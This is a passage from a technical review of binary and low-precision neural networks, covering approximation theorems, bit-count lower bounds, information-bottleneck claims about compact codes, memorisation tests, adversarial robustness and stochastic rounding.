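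Ding and colleagues call this overhead small because (1/ε)^(d/n) grows much faster as ε shrinks. At ordinary accuracies, the guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests. For ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, and its fifth power is about 13,000.

That analysis assumes exact arithmetic in the activations, but *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) does not. It studies networks in which the inputs, the outputs, and the result of every weighted sum and activation are fixed-point numbers, meaning whole-number multiples of 1/s up to some largest value. Even with weights of only −1 and +1, such networks can exactly match every function from fixed-point inputs to fixed-point outputs. This holds for the rounded versions of most of the common activation functions, including max(0, x), the sigmoid and GELU, as long as the numbers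 have at least five bits.

The activation function matters, though. Park and colleagues showed that binary weights fail when the activation function is five times the "hard tanh", a function that cuts its input off at 0 and 1. Every output of that activation is a multiple of 5/s, where 1/s is the gap between neighboring fixed-point numbers, and so are the sums and differences of those outputs. The final sum can therefore reach only one fixed-point number in five, apart from the largest and smallest values, where the arithmetic cuts off. Weights with more bits could usually make those steps smaller, but weights of −1 and +1 cannot.

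The sign function fails for a similar reason. A sum of −1 and +1 outputs changes in steps of two, so it cannot represent most fixed-point numbers without a scale factor. The positive result therefore applies to binary-weight networks whose activations keep several bits.

Two features of Park and colleagues' networks make the result easier to obtain. Each unit may skip any of its inputs, which in effect gives each connection a third possible value, zero, and the bias added to each sum has high precision. A network without skipping can get the same effect by duplicating hidden units, since two copies with opposite weights cancel. Park and colleagues note that this may not work in the first layer, because designers do not normally duplicate the inputs.

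The proof builds what is in effect a lookup table, with a group of units for every possible input. Ten 8-bit inputs would require about 10²⁴ groups. The theorem shows that binary networks can compute any function in principle, but it doesn't show that a network of practical size can compute a particular one.

### Networks with binary activations

Networks of threshold units can only compute functions that are constant on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions, because every unit's output is constant on each side of its boundary. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) proves that two hidden layers with real weights are enough to compute all such functions. One hidden layer is not enough when there are two or more inputs. With two inputs, each unit's boundary is a line, and in a network with one hidden layer, crossing that line changes the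 output by the same amount everywhere along it. A function that equals 1 in one quarter of the plane and 0 elsewhere changes value along only half of each boundary line, so one hidden layer cannot compute it.

Khalife and colleagues also showed that a function with p regions takes at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 hidden units if errors on the region boundaries do not matter. This fits a design with one first-layer unit to separate each pair of regions and one second-layer unit to recognise each region. For ten regions, the bound is 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 units. Khalife and colleagues then proposed a shortcut that lets the network's output weights vary linearly with the input. Such networks can compute every function that is linear on each region, including all the functions of networks with the activation max(0, s).

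Suitable weights may exist without being easy to find. Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best weights for any fixed design, but its running time grows as a power of the number of training examples. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of first-layer units, so it is 100 for a network with ten of each.

Binary weights increase the need for a second hidden layer. With real weights, one hidden layer of threshold units cannot represent every piecewise constant function exactly, but it can approximate any continuous function as closely as required. Yayla, Günzel and colleagues (2021) showed in *Universal Approximation Theorems of Fully Connected Binarized Neural Networks* that one hidden layer with binary weights cannot approximate every continuous function this closely, however wide it is.

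Their counterexample is a ridge, a function of two inputs that equals 1 wherever x₁ = 0 and falls to 0 at x₁ = ±1. Consider two points on the ridge, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two points off it, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A unit with weights +1 and +1 computes the same sum, 1, at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the same sum, −1, at the other two points. Its outputs at the two ridge points therefore have the same total as its outputs at the two points off the ridge. The other choices of signs also pair each ridge point with a point off the ridge, so the totals are equal for every unit and every weighted sum of units. The target's values total 2 at the ridge points and 0 at the other two, so the network must be wrong by at least ½ at one of the four points.

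Ternary weights would rule out this particular counterexample, because a unit could then depend on x₁ alone, but the obstacle would remain. Any finite set of weight values gives a unit's boundary only finitely many possible directions. Sums of functions that each vary along only one of a fixed, finite set of directions cannot approximate every continuous function of two or more inputs. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) also use this classical fact in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*.

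When the inputs are binary, one hidden layer is enough to represent any function of them. Yayla and colleagues do this with 2ᵈ hidden units for d inputs. Each unit takes one possible input string as its weights, with a threshold so high that only that string makes it output +1. Real-valued output weights then set the network's output for each string separately.

The construction for real inputs uses this lookup layer as the second hidden layer. The first hidden layer cuts the input space into small cells with diagonal boundaries, and each second-layer unit detects the code of one cell. If the target function is Lipschitz, meaning its slope has an upper limit, it changes little within a cell, so making the cells small enough reduces the error to any required level.

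Here, arbitrary accuracy comes from adding up more and more binary outputs. Ding and colleagues had left low-precision activations out of their analysis, arguing that limited output precision rules out arbitrary accuracy. Their argument holds for a network of fixed size.

Yayla and colleagues show that the real-valued output weights can be replaced with copies of units and one scale factor. For example, to reproduce output weights of 0.5 and −0.75, the layer uses two copies of the first unit with weight +1 and three copies of the second with weight −1, and the network multiplies the total by ¼.

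### Subnetworks of a random network

With enough width, a binary network can match a smaller network without choosing the signs of its weights. Suppose every weight is a random sign that never changes, and training can only delete connections and set thresholds. If the smaller network has a million ternary weights, a random network 40 times as wide in every layer, with each input repeated 40 times, can almost certainly reproduce it.

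Each unit of the target has 40 counterparts in the random network, and each counterpart has 40 connections to the copies of each unit in the layer below. To match a target weight of +1 or −1, pruning keeps one connection with that weight and deletes the other 39. To match a weight of 0, it deletes all 40. This can fail only if all 40 random signs agree, which has a probability of 2 in 2⁴⁰. There are 40 million such groups of connections, so the chance that any group fails is below one in 10,000. The random network therefore almost certainly contains every ternary network of the target's shape.

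The necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the target's size. But the random network has 1.6 billion connections, and the list of which to keep takes up to one bit for each. All the information about the task must be in that list, because the signs are random. Deleting connections also adds zero to the available weights, so the resulting subnetwork is no longer strictly binary.

### Why rounding a random direction costs only 37 degrees

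These constructions are designed to imitate any weights. Typical weights may need much less extra width and depth, and Anderson and Berg base their explanation of why binary networks work on this idea. The 37-degree angle they found between random weight vectors and their binarized versions follows from a short calculation.

Let w be a vector of n weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let b be the vector of their signs. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Each weight times its own sign is its absolute value, so the dot product is |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The vector b has length √n. This gives

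cos(angle) = (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / (√n × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)).

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns this into the average absolute weight divided by the square root of the average squared weight. As n grows, the average square approaches 1. The average absolute value approaches

2 × ∫₀^∞ x e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

The angle whose cosine is 0.798 is about 37 degrees. The variation around it shrinks as 1/√n for a vector of n weights, so with 1,000 weights the angle rarely falls outside 35 to 39 degrees.

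In the formula, the angle depends on how similar the weights are in size. Rounding doesn't change the direction of weights of equal size, and it turns weights spread uniformly between −1 and 1 by 30 degrees. For a unit that reads only one input out of 1,000, the cosine is 1/√1000, an angle of 88 degrees, so almost nothing of the original direction is left. The argument therefore applies best to units that use all their inputs about equally, and rounding does more damage the more a unit relies on a few of them.

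A later version of the paper by Anderson and Berg extends the analysis to ternary weights and activations. For normally distributed weights, the ternary rounding that least changes the weight vector's direction sets about 46% of the weights to zero and turns the vector by 26 degrees. The best rounding to four values (two bits) turns it by about 20 degrees.

In Anderson and Berg's CIFAR-10 network, the latent weights outside the first layer were roughly normally distributed, and their angles to the binary weights were close to 37 degrees, slightly larger in the higher layers. When they replaced the binary weights with the latent weights in all the convolutional layers, accuracy fell by only 3 percent, and the first layer caused the entire loss.

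Each first-layer unit reads 27 numbers, from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Three directions in that 27-dimensional space account for 90% of the variation in the images, and the first two correspond to patches of uniform colour. Because the variation is so concentrated, a modest rotation of the weight vector can change the unit's sums a great deal. Anderson and Berg suggest rotating the data before rounding, as an alternative to a continuous first layer.

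In the simple case of linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, a binary weight can represent a real one by averaging to it during training. If the best real weight is 0.4, the latent weight, whose sign sets the binary weight, hovers around zero. The binary weight is then +1 for 70% of the steps and −1 for the other 30%, so it averages 0.4. When training ends, each weight stays at one of its two values, but the resulting errors partly cancel in a unit with many inputs.

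Rounding might do more damage to weights learned without it than to these latent weights, which had adapted to it. Park and colleagues give a small artificial example that rounds weights to fixed-point numbers instead of signs. Their network outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1 and −1 when they are all −1, but rounding swaps the two answers. The network relies on the combined effect of many tiny weights, and rounding either sets them to zero or doubles them.

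### The minimum number of bits

A network architecture with B bits of weights and thresholds has 2ᴮ possible settings, so it can compute at most 2ᴮ functions. To be able to compute every function in a set of M, it needs at least log₂ M bits, however it is constructed.

Theorems about real-weight networks often seem to do better because they count parameters but ignore each one's precision. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme case. The formula a × cos(b × cos(⌊cx⌋)), where ⌊cx⌋ is cx rounded down to a whole number, has only three parameters. With suitable values of a, b and c, it can approximate any continuous function of x between 0 and 1 as closely as required, because the digits of the parameters encode the function.

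Mao and Xu therefore measure storage in bits. With m bits, a method can represent at most 2ᵐ functions. Its worst-case error is the largest distance from any function in the target class to the nearest of these. The metric entropy of the class at m bits is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of 2ᵐ functions can achieve, so no method that uses m bits can do better.

For functions with r derivatives and d inputs, the error of a network stored in m bits cannot shrink faster than about m^(−r/d). Deep networks with real weights can reach an error of N^(−2r/d) with N parameters, but only because each parameter can hold many bits. With two inputs, one derivative and a target error of 0.01, a network needs at least 10,000 bits, ignoring constants. A deep network with real weights can reach that error with 100 parameters, so each must hold about 100 bits.

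Cheng and colleagues proved that d + 1 hidden units are the fewest that can approximate any continuous function of d inputs, for d of at least 2. In their design, d units determine which cell of a fine grid contains the input. The last unit then looks up the function's value in that cell from the digits of one huge whole number stored in the network. The activation function is an elaborate lookup rule that nobody would use in practice.

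The number of units stays fixed as the error ε shrinks, but the stored number needs more bits, on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ for functions with a limited slope. It has been proved that no network of fixed size can need fewer in the worst case, whatever its activation function. In tests reported with that proof, the stored numbers ran to around ten million bits.

The same trade appears when a network only has to fit a finite list of examples. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, build deep networks that reproduce the labels of N points with far fewer than N parameters. They project the points onto a line, divide them into blocks, and encode each block's positions and labels as two long whole numbers. The network finds a point's block and extracts its label digit by digit. For a million points, the narrow version needs on the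 order of 4,000 parameters, ignoring constants. A million arbitrary two-way labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 250 bits on average, far more than an ordinary 16- or 32-bit weight can.

One-bit weights cannot store extra information in their precision, so the number of weights in a binary network is nearly its number of bits, apart from the thresholds and any layers that stay at full precision. A binary network starts with no disadvantage against a full-precision network with the same number of bits, but it falls behind because known constructions use its bits inefficiently.

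### The price for one function

For example, suppose a network must approximate a function of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 0.01. The function's output never changes by more than the larger of the two input changes.

Cheng and colleagues' design needs three hidden units and one whole number about 94,000 bits long. Yayla and colleagues' binary construction needs about 400 units in the first hidden layer, 200 for each diagonal direction, and about 20,000 in the second, one for each cell. Connecting the two layers takes 8 million binary weights, 85 times as many bits as the single number, and the network also has 20,000 real output weights. Halving the error makes Cheng and colleagues' number four times as long and multiplies the number of binary weights by eight.

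Most of this excess arises because binary weights cannot be zero, so a unit cannot skip an input. To recognise its cell, a second-layer unit only has to detect whether the input lies between two neighbouring boundaries in each of the two directions, which takes four of the 400 first-layer outputs. The other 396 weights are there only because the unit cannot skip those outputs. If units could skip inputs, as they can in Park and colleagues' networks, 80,000 connections would be enough, although the network would also have to record which connections exist.

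Kong and colleagues' bound implies that any network of threshold units without real-valued shortcuts needs at least 49 units in its first layer to reach this accuracy on a function that ranges from 0 to 1, no matter how many layers follow.

For networks of practical size, counting bits gives a much lower minimum for the number of weights. A binary network needs 16 times as many weights to have as many bits as a 16-bit network. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the width, so a binary network four times as wide matches it in bits. No theorem shows that four times the width is enough to recover the 16-bit network's functions, and the constructions proven to do so need far more.

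## The case that scarce capacity forces parsimonious representations

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) argue that limited expressive power forces binary networks to form compact codes. In their account, a full-precision network can pass on details specific to single training examples, and it overfits when it relies on them. A binary network has too little expressive power to do this, so each layer must use its limited capacity for information that predicts the label. They write that its codes "tend to be parsimonious right from the beginning of the training", and that this makes binary networks less prone to overfitting and harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. However, a binary layer of ordinary width can encode far more than its input's label, so whether its codes are compact depends on training.

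### Measuring what a layer keeps

Raj and colleagues measure compactness with mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a hidden code T is the average number of bits it takes to identify the code,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of inputs that produce the code t. The mutual information between the input X and the code is the amount by which learning the code reduces uncertainty about the input, and it is the same in both directions:

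I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the code is known. With fixed weights and deterministic rounding, the input determines the code, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(T). Similarly, I(T;Y) is the number of bits of information the code gives about the label Y.

Suppose a layer of two binary units receives eight equally likely inputs, four labelled +1 and four labelled −1. It gives all the +1 inputs one code, splits the −1 inputs evenly between two other codes, and never uses the fourth. If T is the code and Y the label, then H(T) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, so the layer keeps 1.5 of the 3 bits that identify an input. The code determines the label, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit, the maximum. The other half bit distinguishes the two groups of −1 inputs, which doesn't help predict the label. A parsimonious representation would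 give both groups the same code and keep 1 bit.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed in 1999, turns this into a goal. The best code minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where a larger β puts more weight on predicting the label. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky later applied the idea to deep networks by treating each hidden layer as such a code. Each layer is a point on the information plane, a graph with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other, and the point moves during training. Later layers cannot gain information about the input or the label, because each receives only the previous layer's output.

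Full-precision layers are hard to place on this graph. Almost every input produces a different combination of real-valued outputs, so I(X;T) takes its largest possible value (12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs) and stays there throughout training. Researchers usually sort each unit's output into a fixed number of bins and measure the information in the bin numbers, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Binary units have only two possible outputs, so they need no binning.

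### Two phases of training, and an objection

The idea that ordinary networks first fit and then compress comes from Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their inputs were the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings, each with one of two labels. Their full-precision networks had narrow hidden layers and used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and +1. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and averaged the results over 50 random starts.

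In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that random noise in the training steps drives this compression, and that compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. But in their own experiments, networks trained on only 5% of the inputs lost information about the label as they compressed, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of that overfitting to the compression.

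Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replaced tanh with max(0, s), and the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They explain this using a single unit. When its weight is small, a tanh unit operates on the nearly linear part of its curve, and its outputs spread over many bins. As training increases the weight, the outputs cluster near −1 and +1 until they occupy only two bins and carry about 1 bit. Because max(0, s) has no upper limit, its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

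They also removed the randomness from training by using all the data at every step, and tanh networks compressed much as before. Compression also did not track performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs compressed and still overfitted somewhat, while networks that never compressed generalised well in some settings and badly in others.

This matters for binary networks because a sign unit starts with only two possible values, a state that a tanh unit reaches late in training. If compression comes from units reaching that state, binary networks should lack a separate compression phase whatever their capacity. Saxe and colleagues also trained a full-precision network with no activation function on 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the target. It lost information about the 70 irrelevant inputs while it was fitting the relevant ones, so full-precision networks can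 also fit and discard information at the same time.

The dispute is unsettled. Using better estimators, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell found compression in networks whose activation functions do not level off, though the amount varied with the activation function and the random initialization (*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) still describes training as fitting followed by compression.

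### What Raj and colleagues observed

Raj and colleagues trained binary networks with five hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units on the 12-bit task. They used 80% of the 4,096 inputs for training, ran 8,000 epochs and averaged five runs. For the backward pass they used the straight-through estimator and, in separate experiments, two smoother approximations of the sign function's derivative. They kept the 30-bin estimator, although binary units fill only two of the bins.

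The three versions behaved alike. The layers hardly moved for the first few epochs, which Raj and colleagues attribute to the time latent weights need before their signs begin to flip. Then I(T;Y) rose quickly. I(X;T) was low from the start, and no separate compression phase followed. Validation loss, measured on the 20% of inputs held out of training, did not rise.

By contrast, in full-precision networks trained on the same task, validation loss jumped after about 1,000 epochs and the layers lost information about the label. This happened both with tanh and with a straight-line version of it cut off at −1 and +1.

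The second experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The binary network had a first hidden layer of 1,024 units followed by layers of 20 units, and it trained for 5,000 epochs. This time I(X;T) fell a lot while the network was fitting the labels. Raj and colleagues attribute the large drop to the many background pixels, which are irrelevant to the digit and easy to discard. In a third experiment, on 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe labeled "x wins" or "x loses", the pattern resembled the one on the 12-bit task.

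These experiments support the claim that binary networks do not fit first and compress afterwards. They give less support to the claim that the codes are parsimonious from the beginning. Raj and colleagues report almost no reduction in I(X;T) during training. That is true of the 12-bit task, but on MNIST the codes became compact only as training went on.

The comparison of validation loss has a different weakness, because the binary and full-precision networks differed in more than precision. On the 12-bit task, the binary networks used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the two full-precision networks that overfitted used 0.0004 and a third used 0.001. The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. If progress scaled with it, 8,000 epochs of binary training would correspond to 2,000 epochs for the tanh network, which began to overfit well before then. The activation function mattered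 too. The third full-precision network used a smooth curve close to the sign function and overfitted less than the other two, although nothing in it was binary.

Raj and colleagues did not vary width, learning rate and activation one at a time. They report a small generalisation gap for the binary networks, with validation accuracy close to training accuracy. They don't report that the binary networks were more accurate on held-out data than the full-precision ones.

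### How much of the result is arithmetic

Low values of I(X;T) alone are not evidence of what training selected, because m binary units can never hold more than m bits. The layers of the network for the 12-bit task can hold at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits, so the first layer has to discard at least 2 of the input's 12 bits, and the last at least 10, whatever the weights. By comparison, two tanh units sorted into 30 bins each could register up to 9.8 bits.

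On this task the network is also too small to memorise its training examples. It has 280 binary weights leading into its hidden units. Because the inputs to each unit are binary, only a limited number of threshold values make any difference, and the 30 thresholds together add about 104 bits. The two units of the last hidden layer produce only four codes, and choosing a label for each takes 4 bits. The network can therefore compute at most about 2³⁸⁸ functions. Its 3,277 training examples have 2³²⁷⁷ possible labellings, so it can fit only a tiny fraction of them. This supports the claim that binary networks lack the capacity to store individual examples, but only for a network with 30 hidden units.

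The constraint loosens quickly as layers widen. Twenty binary units have 1,048,576 possible codes. If each of MNIST's 60,000 training images got a random code, about 94% would have a unique one. The narrowest layers of the MNIST network could therefore keep enough information to distinguish nearly all the training images.

Estimates for layers of that size are also unreliable, as Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) point out in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. An entropy estimate from N examples cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 15.9 bits for 60,000 images. A layer that gives every image its own code reaches this ceiling however much information it holds. When they tested 1,000 samples of artificial data with a known entropy, their estimates began to fall short of the true value at around seven or eight binary units. By their rule, 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about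 ten units, but a layer of 20 would need some 2.7 billion unless it uses only a small part of its possible codes.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained a network like the one Raj and colleagues used for MNIST, but added a ten-unit layer whose information they could measure reliably. The information in that layer dropped steeply within the first hundred epochs and ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which fits about one code per digit. The compression on MNIST is therefore real, at least in this design.

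Their results also suggest why binary networks appear to compress from the first epoch while full-precision ones first gain information. Random starting weights give binary units essentially random patterns of +1 and −1, which have high entropy. In a full-precision network, small starting weights produce small outputs that fall into a few bins, so the entropy estimate is low. The two kinds of network therefore start at opposite ends of the scale before training, for reasons unrelated to expressive power.

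In one of Raj and colleagues' side results, sorting real-valued sums into bins must have created a misleading loss of information. On the 12-bit task, the first batch normalisation step seemed to lose information about the label, and they concluded that the step has drawbacks. But after training, normalisation shifts and rescales each sum by fixed amounts, which is reversible and so cannot change mutual information.

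### The shuffled-label test

The most direct evidence that binary networks cannot store individual examples is an experiment in the paper's appendix. Raj and colleagues trained a full-precision tanh network and a binary network on MNIST with shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys any connection between image and label, so a network can exceed about 10% accuracy on its training images only by memorising them.

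As the full-precision network trained on shuffled labels, its training accuracy and validation loss both rose, and its hidden layers gained information about the input and the labels. The binary network's training accuracy did not rise, and the small amount of information its last layer held about the input and the labels decreased. Raj and colleagues conclude that the limited expressive power of binary networks prevents them from learning noise, and they take this as a sign that such networks learn meaningful relationships instead of memorising.

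The experiment used a single model of each kind, so it does not show how much the outcome varies between runs. The paper also does not state the size of the binary network. If it was the one from the main MNIST experiment, it had 784 × 1,024 weights in the first layer and 824,296 in all. The labels of 60,000 images contain 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000, so the network's weights would have had about four times as many bits as it needed to record every label.

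Having enough bits is necessary for memorising but not sufficient. In a network of this shape, the layers of 20 units and the output layer have only about 1,000 weights in total, so they could not assign arbitrary labels to 60,000 different codes. The first two layers would have to do nearly all the grouping of images by their shuffled labels.

But memorising only some of the labels takes far fewer bits. By the same kind of counting, a network needs at least about 3,800 bits to get 20% of 60,000 random ten-way labels right, which is less than half a percent of the bits in this network's weights. Real architectures use their bits less efficiently than this minimum assumes, but a shortage of bits is still unlikely to explain why training accuracy does not move at all. A failure of training is more likely. Pure noise gives the straight-through estimator no consistent direction in which to move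 the latent weights, and the binary networks in the main MNIST experiment had a learning rate of only 0.00001.

The test measured what Arpit and colleagues call the effective capacity of one network under one training procedure. Raj and colleagues interpret the result as a limit on representational capacity. Distinguishing the two would require testing wider binary networks and higher learning rates, with several runs of each. Large enough binary networks can provably fit noise, as the section on memorisation explains.

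### Whether compact codes lead to better predictions

A network can memorise its training data even when its hidden code is perfectly compact. Suppose a network memorised all the shuffled MNIST labels, and its last hidden layer gave every image with the same label the same code. On the training images, that layer would keep about 3.3 bits about the input and all the information about the label, which is ideal by the information bottleneck standard. The network would still have learned nothing that holds for new images. It would store the memorised labels in its weights, which I(X;T) does not measure.

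Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that, for a deterministic rule, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple function from an essentially random one, because shuffling the inputs does not change the mutual information. They handle this by treating a unit's output as a probability. The 2020 review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* found no rigorous connection between the binned measure of mutual information and the error on new data.

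That leaves the question to experiments, and Nothnagel and Geiger ran the largest on networks with binary activations. They kept the weights at full precision, so their results cover binary activations but not one-bit weights. They trained 375 networks on the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varying the architecture and the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. In a large majority of the experiments, the information in the measured layers ended at least 25% below its peak.

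They then checked whether networks with more compact codes were more accurate on held-out data. For each of 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer, they computed the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy at the end of training. It ranges from −1, where the most compact networks are always the most accurate, to +1, where they are always the least accurate. Compact codes went with higher accuracy in four combinations and lower accuracy in twelve, and the correlation was not statistically significant in the other three. Two of the twelve come from layers too wide for reliable estimates.

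The strongest correlation in favour of compact codes, −0.76, came from the MNIST networks modelled on those of Raj and colleagues. In these networks, stronger weight decay increased the information in the code and lowered accuracy, which Nothnagel and Geiger interpret as underfitting. On FashionMNIST, a small network gave a correlation of +0.77. Nothnagel and Geiger explain this by arguing that a code can become compact by losing irrelevant detail or by losing information the task requires, as happens in underfitting. This is a serious problem for the argument from scarce capacity, because a shortage of capacity could cause either loss, and I(X;T) would fall in both cases.

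Networks with more bits per activation behave similarly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks with 8-bit activations throughout, so they could compute the information exactly instead of choosing bins. On the 12-bit task, the last hidden layer compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with max(0, s). On MNIST, they saw small compression phases in a network that narrowed to two units, which reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without so narrow a layer passed 95%, and their hidden layers lost almost no information about the input. Low precision alone did not force these networks to be parsimonious.

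Lorenzen and colleagues caution that binary networks compute and train differently from the networks they studied, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, a binary layer of 1,024 units can hold as many bits as an 8-bit layer of 128 units, and designers normally make binary layers wide.

Some findings are more favourable to the idea. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression was associated with better generalisation only in the last layer. They also found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, increased compression and prevented overfitting. This is consistent with the view that compact codes help, but equally consistent with the penalty causing both effects separately. Geiger (2020) reviewed the field in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found both supporting and conflicting empirical evidence. He argues that much of what looks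 like compression is geometric, meaning that a layer's outputs draw closer together without losing information in the strict sense. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks with built-in noise, in which mutual information is finite, and called the link between compression and generalisation questionable.

*Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) presents binary networks as evidence for a related view, that learning is a form of compression. It judges compression by algorithmic simplicity, meaning how short a program could generate a given object. A network could become simpler in that sense without its hidden codes keeping less information about the input, so the paper supports the broader intuition but leaves open whether hidden codes do keep less.

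### Resistance to altered inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. Raj and colleagues suggest that binary networks are largely immune to such changes because their layers lack the capacity to represent them. A slight change in the input slightly changes the sums inside the network, and the sign function discards any change that leaves a sum on the same side of its threshold. But a tiny change that carries a sum across the threshold flips the output from −1 to +1, the largest change the unit can make.

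Raj and colleagues rely on *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) for the immunity itself. That study used MNIST to compare full-precision networks, plain binary networks, and binary networks with a small learned scale factor in the hidden layers. The table gives the accuracy of the largest undefended networks. In the white-box test, the attacker used each network's own gradient to change every pixel by up to 30% of its range in one step. In the black-box test, the attacker saw only the network's answers, so it trained a substitute on them and used the substitute's gradient.

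| Network | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network's advantage vanished when the attacker stopped using its gradient, and the scaled version never had an advantage under this attack. Galloway and colleagues attribute the advantage to gradient masking, in which a network's gradient becomes useless to an attacker although damaging inputs still exist, and they call the resulting security false. Plain binary networks had outputs about four times as large as those of the others, which flattens the gradient, and the sign function makes it jagged. Binary networks held out better against one strong multi-step attack, especially when the network redrew some of its weights at random on every pass. That defence works by confusing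 the attacker, which has nothing to do with small capacity.

Galloway and colleagues' results also count against the scarcity explanation. When they made the plain binary network four times as wide, its accuracy under the weakest version of the one-step attack rose from 75% to 89%. If the network resisted attacks because it lacked room for perturbations, widening it should have made it easier to fool.

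Later work found that gradient masking affects low-precision networks more generally. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) noted that researchers had no consensus on how robust such networks are, and introduced attacks designed to get around gradient masking. In *ARBiBench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the 2020 paper as finding that vanishing gradients make these networks falsely appear robust.

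Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing seven ways of making an 18-layer network binary against ten attacks. They scored each network by the share of its normal accuracy that survived. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the full-precision network kept 32% on average and the binary ones between 6% and 21%. On ImageNet, the binary networks did better, keeping between 27% and 51% compared with 14% for the full-precision network. Under black-box attacks that use only the predicted class, every binary network scored higher than the full-precision one on both datasets. Under black-box attacks that use the network's numerical scores, the binary networks also scored higher on ImageNet, but five of the seven scored lower on CIFAR-10.

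To explain the reversal, Zhao and colleagues built a ten-class version of ImageNet and varied its size. With 6,000 images per class, the full-precision network was more robust, but as they cut the number to 1,200, the binary network overtook it. Making both networks narrower also favoured the binary one. Overfitting should matter most when data is scarce, so this result best fits Raj and colleagues' view. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure what information the hidden codes kept, and robustness to attack does not establish accuracy on ordinary new images. For black-box attacks, they suggest another cause. Binary networks base their decisions on smaller regions of the image, which an attacker with a limited number of queries is less likely to hit.

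Binary networks are still vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) recast the search for a damaging change as an optimisation problem over binary variables and solved it with methods from physics. Flipping a sparse set of pixels changed the prediction of a binary network that reads full-size MNIST digits.

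## The case that rounding noise smooths the learned function

Raj and colleagues trace the advantage of binary networks to compact hidden codes. An older explanation, from the papers that introduced the training method, is that rounding adds noise to the weights at every training step, so the network cannot depend on the fine adjustments that fit single examples. If this is right, noisier rounding should reduce overfitting even in a network that ends up with full-precision weights, and rounding that adds no noise should not help.

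### Random rounding as a form of dropout

In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux and colleagues argued that only the average value of a weight needs high precision, so the weights used in each pass can be noisy, and the noise may even help. The closest existing method was DropConnect, which sets a random half of the weights to zero in every pass. Stochastic rounding keeps the average at the latent weight w and adds a variance of 1 − w², because the square of the rounded weight is always 1. For w = 0.4, the standard deviation is √0.84, or about 0.92, more than twice the weight. DropConnect would give it a standard deviation of 0.4, assuming the surviving weights are doubled to preserve the average.

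Courbariaux and colleagues trained networks with the activation max(0, s) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house-number digits. The table shows the share of test images each network misclassified.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 1.30% | 10.64% | 2.44% |
| Deterministic rounding | 1.29% | 9.90% | 2.30% |
| Stochastic rounding | 1.18% | 8.27% | 2.15% |

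Both kinds of rounding also slowed training on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, deterministic rounding made no difference, and ordinary dropout, with an error of 1.01%, beat both. The MNIST figures average six runs, with a spread of 0.04 to 0.08 points. The paper gives no spread for the other two datasets.

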